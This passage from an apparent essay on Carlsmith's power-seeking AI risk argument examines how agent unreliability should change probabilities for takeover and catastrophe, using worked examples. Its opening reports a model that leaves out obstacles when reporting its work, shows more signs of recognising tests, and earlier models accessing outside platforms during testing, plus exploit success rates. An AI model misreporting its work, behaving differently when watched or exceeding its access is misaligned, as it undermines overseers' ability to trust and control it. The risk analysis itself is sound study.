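The delay lasted less than two months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after improving the isolation of its research systems and building a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. But GPT-6.2 Astra is among the models that more often leave out obstacles when reporting on their work, a fault similar to one that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae also reports that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, testing will give developers fewer warnings, as Carlsmith feared.

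The new model is also more capable of doing harm. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It still couldn't break into a fully protected target, and OpenAI tightened the default limits on what the model will help users do. OpenAI's defences and its models' harmful abilities both improved during the autumn, and nobody outside the company has shown which improved faster.

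Competition may have shortened the delay. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both companies had said it would make sense to pace development after their models accessed outside platforms during tests. Carlsmith expects these pressures to weaken the response to warnings, though the timing doesn't prove that competition determined the release date.

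These events justify lowering the probability that power-seeking escalates, but not by much. OpenAI repeatedly stopped work, looked for causes and fixed what it found, but the pauses were short and voluntary, and the agents were still clumsy enough for people to catch.

### Catastrophe, and harm without power-seeking

Carlsmith gives Catastrophe a probability of 95%. An agent's failure rate hardly matters to this premise, because by this stage AI systems have already taken control and kept it.

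Most of the remaining doubt concerns what those systems would do with the future. Carlsmith considers whether they might create something valuable, perhaps because intelligent systems tend to arrive at similar objectives, but he doesn't find this very likely. Unreliable systems might be worse at creating a good future even if they wanted one, which would raise the premise's probability slightly above 95%. They might also lose control and allow people to recover it. The disempowerment would then not have been permanent, so Disempowerment would be false and Catastrophe would not apply.

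Unreliable agents can also do terrible harm without seeking power. One might delete a hospital's records or mismanage a power station. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the Chernobyl disaster cost about $770 billion, so an AI accident could conceivably cost more than a trillion dollars. Such an accident still wouldn't make Power-Seeking true, because the damage would not come from an attempt to gain power.

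Expecting unreliable agents to cause more accidents is therefore a good reason to want better safeguards, but not to assign this argument a higher probability. The exception would be an accident that left governments or companies too weak to stop a different system that was seeking power.

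## Assigning probabilities when the condition is met by degrees

Combining the effects of unreliability on the separate premises into a single estimate requires a starting probability for each premise and a method for combining them. Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises in 2021 and multiplied them.

### Carlsmith's figures

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
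|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises. Dividing the unrounded 2021 total by 65% gives 7.9%, which was his probability that all five later premises are true if Possibility is true.

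He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that most of the people he often discussed these issues with already found them alarming.

As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises. He kept Possibility at 65% and assigned 35% to Alignment Difficulty and 20% to the claim that misaligned systems will then disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He doubts the exercise removes much bias, though, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

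The short version leaves out the Incentives premise, so he lowered his probability for Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35%. If nobody has a strong reason to want such systems, a badly aligned one is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Anyone who changes an earlier premise should similarly reconsider the probabilities of the later ones.

The same applies when the meaning of an earlier premise changes. Carlsmith advises readers assigning overall probabilities to remember that some fairly weak systems meet his low standard for advanced capabilities. He has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

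Likewise, if agents that plan badly are enough to make Possibility true, the later premises should get lower probabilities than they would for reliable planners.

### Uncertainty and degree

Someone who says that the planning condition is "50% satisfied" may mean that there is an even chance that AI systems will meet it. Or she may know exactly how the systems behave and mean that they are a borderline case, like a man with thinning hair who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. More evidence about how the systems behave could settle the question only in the first case.

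Vague words like "bald" give rise to the sorites paradox, in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet losing all of them does. Dorothy Edgington proposed a solution in which a statement such as "he is bald" has a "verity", a degree of closeness to clear truth. Decock and Douven (2017) explain that her solution assumes that verities obey the mathematical rules of probability. For example, the verity of "he is bald and short" is the verity of "he is bald" multiplied by the verity of "he is short" given that he is bald. Carlsmith uses the same rule to combine his premises.

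A degree of planning can obey the same rules as a probability without being interchangeable with one, so the shared rules don't justify treating it as one more probability in the chain. Heights and prices, for example, can each be summed, but adding a height to a price is meaningless.

Decock and Douven argue that verities may derive from how our concepts relate to each other. On an account like theirs, an agent's degree of planning would depend on how close it is to clear cases of planning, such as a person arranging a trip. An agent could be halfway to a clear case without being half as dangerous as an agent that clearly plans.

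Philosophers still disagree about what such degrees are. Edgington suggests that her theory and the ordinary division into true and false describe the same thing and do not compete. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this suggestion. Forecasters can avoid the dispute by saying how reliable an agent is without deciding whether to call it a planner.

Anyone assigning a probability to a condition that can be met by degrees has to distinguish uncertainty from degree. If there is a 50% chance that a bridge is complete, a traveller who depends on it has a 50% chance of getting across. If the bridge definitely stops halfway, she has no chance. In other cases half is enough, as when a match of half the usual length will normally still light a fire. Multiplying the chance of success by one half is right for the bridge that may be complete, but wrong for the half-built bridge and the short match.

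### Averaging over reliability

A sounder method treats reliability as a variable, r. For each value that r might have, one estimates how likely that value is and how likely the later premises would be if r had it. One then multiplies the two and adds up the results:

P(later premises) = Σ P(r) × P(later premises | r).

The sign Σ means "add up over all values of r", and the vertical bar means "given".

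In the following example, all the numbers are invented. People can build AI systems with advanced capabilities, and the only question is how reliable the best ones will be on a certain date. Reliability has three levels:

- Low: agents usually fail even at short plans.
- Middle: agents can complete short plans if they can retry, but they usually fail at long plans against alert opponents.
- High: agents can usually complete long plans of that kind too.

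An agent here can be a group that shares its progress.

| Reliability | Probability of this level | Probability of the later premises at this level | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Middle | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| High | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.65% |

The later premises therefore have a probability of 2.65%.

Someone thinking in degrees might instead score the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, by how fully each satisfies the planning condition. The average score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. Multiplying this by 10%, the figure for fully reliable agents, gives 3.5%, which is about a third too high.

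The scores give the wrong total because using them assumes that the later premises have a probability of 5% at the middle level and zero at the low level, whereas the example gives 2% and 0.1%. The same mistake can also make an estimate too low. If the probability at the middle level were 8% instead of 2%, the correct total would be 4.45%, but the scores would still give 3.5%.

Scores of 0.01, 0.2 and 1 would give the right answer in the original example, because they are proportional to the probabilities of the later premises. But choosing those scores requires already knowing the probabilities, so the scores add no information.

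It is also a mistake to calculate the risk from agents' average reliability. Suppose a plan has ten stages, the agent gets one try at each, and its chance of success per stage is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. An agent with the average chance, 70%, would complete the plan 2.8% of the time. But an agent at 50% would complete it 0.1% of the time and one at 90% would do so 34.9% of the time, so the correct figure is the average of those two, 17.5%. Over a long plan, the possibility that agents are very reliable affects the risk much more than their average reliability does.

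A single total hides how uneven the risk is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates considers it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%. In the example here, there is an 80% chance that reliability is low or middle, which would make the risk 2% or less, but three-quarters of the total risk comes from the high level. A forecaster who has time to check only one number in the table should probably check one of the two for high reliability.

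Bates's best estimate of the overall risk, about 1.6%, is harder to accept as a betting probability because it is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very small values more influence than an ordinary average does. For the three levels in the example, a geometric mean would give about 0.6% instead of 2.65%.

We can check which of these is right by imagining 1,000 worlds that match the table. Reliability is low in 500 of them, middle in 300 and high in 200. On average, the later premises would come true in 0.5, 6 and 20 of those worlds respectively, or 26.5 in total. The geometric mean would give about six. Geometric means may still be useful for a different task, combining several people's estimates of the same quantity.

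A single measure of reliability may not be enough, because an agent that always plans but often fails could get the same score as one that rarely plans. The method also works with two variables, such as how often an agent plans and how often its plans succeed. This takes more work, because the forecaster has to estimate a probability for every combination of the two.

### Moving the cut-off

This method doesn't require a cut-off for planning, but Carlsmith's argument does, because an AI system either counts as an APS system or it doesn't. In the example, someone who favours the occasional-competence reading might count agents of middle and high reliability as planners, while someone who favours the sustained-pursuit reading might count only those of high reliability. The table shows how each choice affects the estimate.

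| Levels that count as planning | Probability that agents meet the condition | Later premises, if they do | Product | Risk below the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high | 100% | 2.65% | 2.65% | 0% | 2.65% |
| Middle and high | 50% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.05% | 2.65% |
| High only | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.65% | 2.65% |

A stricter cut-off makes the condition less likely to hold, but it makes the later premises more likely if the condition does hold, because the remaining cases are more dangerous. The total risk stays the same if one also counts the risk from agents below the cut-off, so two people could disagree about which reading of Carlsmith is correct and still agree about how much danger there is.

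Combining figures from different rows gives the wrong answer. Using the strict cut-off for the condition and the looser one for the later premises gives 20% × 5.2%, or about 1%. The opposite combination gives 50% × 10%, or 5%. Carlsmith warns about this slide between weaker and stronger concepts, and here it produces two estimates that differ by a factor of almost five.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with Carlsmith's figures. Suppose a reader agrees with him about the future of AI but counts only reliable planners, and gives those a probability of 30% instead of 65%. If she keeps his 7.9% for the later premises, her estimate falls to 2.4%, even though she disagrees with him only about what counts as planning.

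She should raise the 7.9%, because she has removed the less reliable agents from the cases it covers. If those agents posed no risk, the figure would rise to 17% and the total would still be 5.1%. If they posed some risk, the product for reliable planners would be below 5.1%, and she would need to add the risk from the less reliable agents separately.

Carlsmith makes an allowance of this kind. He describes his 5% as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. For example, systems that fall short of his definition might still seek power, or someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such scenarios, which would raise his estimate by roughly 20% to 40%, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled. In the example, adding the risk below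 the strict cut-off increases the estimate by about a third.

By contrast, a reader who expects agents to be less reliable than Carlsmith did disagrees with him about the facts and should reach a different total. Suppose someone accepts the invented risks for each level but thinks that reliability has a 5% chance of being low, a 20% chance of being middle and a 75% chance of being high. The later premises then have a probability of 7.9%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. (He gives no such breakdown, and many others could produce his figure.) Changing those chances back to 50%, 30% and 20% reduces the probability to 2.65%. If Possibility stays at 65%, the overall estimate falls from 5.1% to 1.7%.

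### Counting one fact once

Since unreliability affects several premises, someone might lower the probability of each one a little. Lowering the probabilities of all five later premises by a fifth would cut their joint probability by two-thirds, from 7.9% to 2.6%. This could be right, but only if each reduction still makes sense assuming the earlier premises are true.

Suppose reliability is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, Power-Seeking has a probability of 20%, and Disempowerment has a probability of 10% if Power-Seeking is true. If it is high, the figures are 80% and 50%. Averaging each premise's probabilities separately gives 50% for Power-Seeking and 30% for Disempowerment, and their product is 15%.

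However, the probability that both are true is 2% if reliability is low and 40% if it is high, which averages to 21%. Multiplying the premises' average probabilities gives too low a figure because it counts the possibility of low reliability against each premise separately. In effect, it includes cases in which agents are reliable enough for Power-Seeking to be true but are unreliable again by the time they could disempower anyone.

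Taking the premises in order also gives 21%. Power-Seeking is four times as likely to be true if reliability is high, so if it is true, the probability that reliability is high rises from 50% to 80%. Agents that have already done a trillion dollars of damage are probably more reliable than one would otherwise have guessed. The probability of Disempowerment given Power-Seeking is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Multiplying this by the 50% probability of Power-Seeking gives 21%.

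Carlsmith's probability for Power-Seeking reflects this kind of reasoning. He says it rises a lot once he assumes that Incentives and Alignment Difficulty are true, because people are then likely to be building systems that are badly aligned but tempting to deploy. He also warns that people may struggle to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so underestimate how closely the premises are related.

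Multiplying averages can also make the estimate too high, if greater reliability makes one premise more likely and the other less likely. Alignment Difficulty, for example, might be more likely for unreliable agents if their bad behaviour looks like ordinary mistakes. Suppose its probability is 50% when reliability is low and 30% when reliability is high, while the probabilities for Disempowerment are still 10% and 50%. The averages are 40% and 30%, which multiply to 12%, but the correct average of the products is 10%.

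The average of the product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance is plus six percentage points in the example with Power-Seeking and minus two in the example with Alignment Difficulty. Forecasters don't need to calculate it if they estimate all the premises together for each value of r and then average the results.

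A reader might lower the 65% for Possibility because she doubts that anyone will build agents that can carry out long plans. That doubt gives her no reason to also lower the probabilities of the later premises if she estimates them assuming that Possibility is true, and so that someone has built such agents.

### From today's agents to later ones

Carlsmith's estimate covers the years up to 2070, so the relevant value of r is that of later agents, which researchers can't measure today. Today's failures are evidence about later reliability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely those failures would be if later agents were going to be unreliable than if they were going to be reliable.

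Suppose a forecaster starts with the original chances of 50%, 30% and 20% for how reliable agents will be in 20 years, and then learns that current agents often fail at long tasks. She thinks the chance of seeing these failures was 90% if later reliability will be low, 70% if it will be middle and 50% if it will be high. The last figure is substantial because a technology that becomes dependable may well go through an undependable stage first.

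To update her estimate, she multiplies each starting chance by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The chances become about 59%, 28% and 13%, and the probability of the later premises falls from 2.65% to 1.9%. If she had treated today's low reliability as permanent, she would have got 0.1%.

Evidence of improvement moves the estimate the other way. If she learned for certain that agents had passed the low level and would not fall back, only the middle and high levels would remain possible, with chances of 60% and 40%. The probability of the later premises would then be 5.2%, the same as for the middle and high levels together in the cut-off table.

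The length of tasks that agents can complete has risen quickly, so a forecast for a later date should usually give more weight to high reliability. Suppose that ten years after the date in the original example, the chances are 20% for low reliability, 30% for middle and 50% for high. The total becomes 0.02% + 0.6% + 5%, or about 5.6%, more than twice the original figure. If the chances were 5%, 15% and 80%, it would be about 8.3%. The total cannot exceed 10%, the probability of the later premises at the high level. Once high reliability is almost certain, a forecaster has to study incentives, alignment and the human response to improve the estimate further.

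The probabilities at each level can also change over time. If better security halved all three by the later date, the 5.6% would fall to 2.8%, close to where it started. If people came to depend so heavily on AI systems that they could no longer switch them off, the probabilities would rise.

How quickly agents improve also matters. Carlsmith notes that if capabilities grow quickly, the world has less time to gain experience with alignment failures and correct them. We can account for this by splitting the high level in two. Suppose the later premises have a probability of 6% if agents became highly reliable slowly and 14% if they did so quickly. If both are equally likely, the figure for the high level is still 10%. But if there is a 75% chance that the improvement was quick, that figure rises to 12%, and the later estimate rises from 5.6% to 6.6%, even though the agents are no more reliable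 than before.
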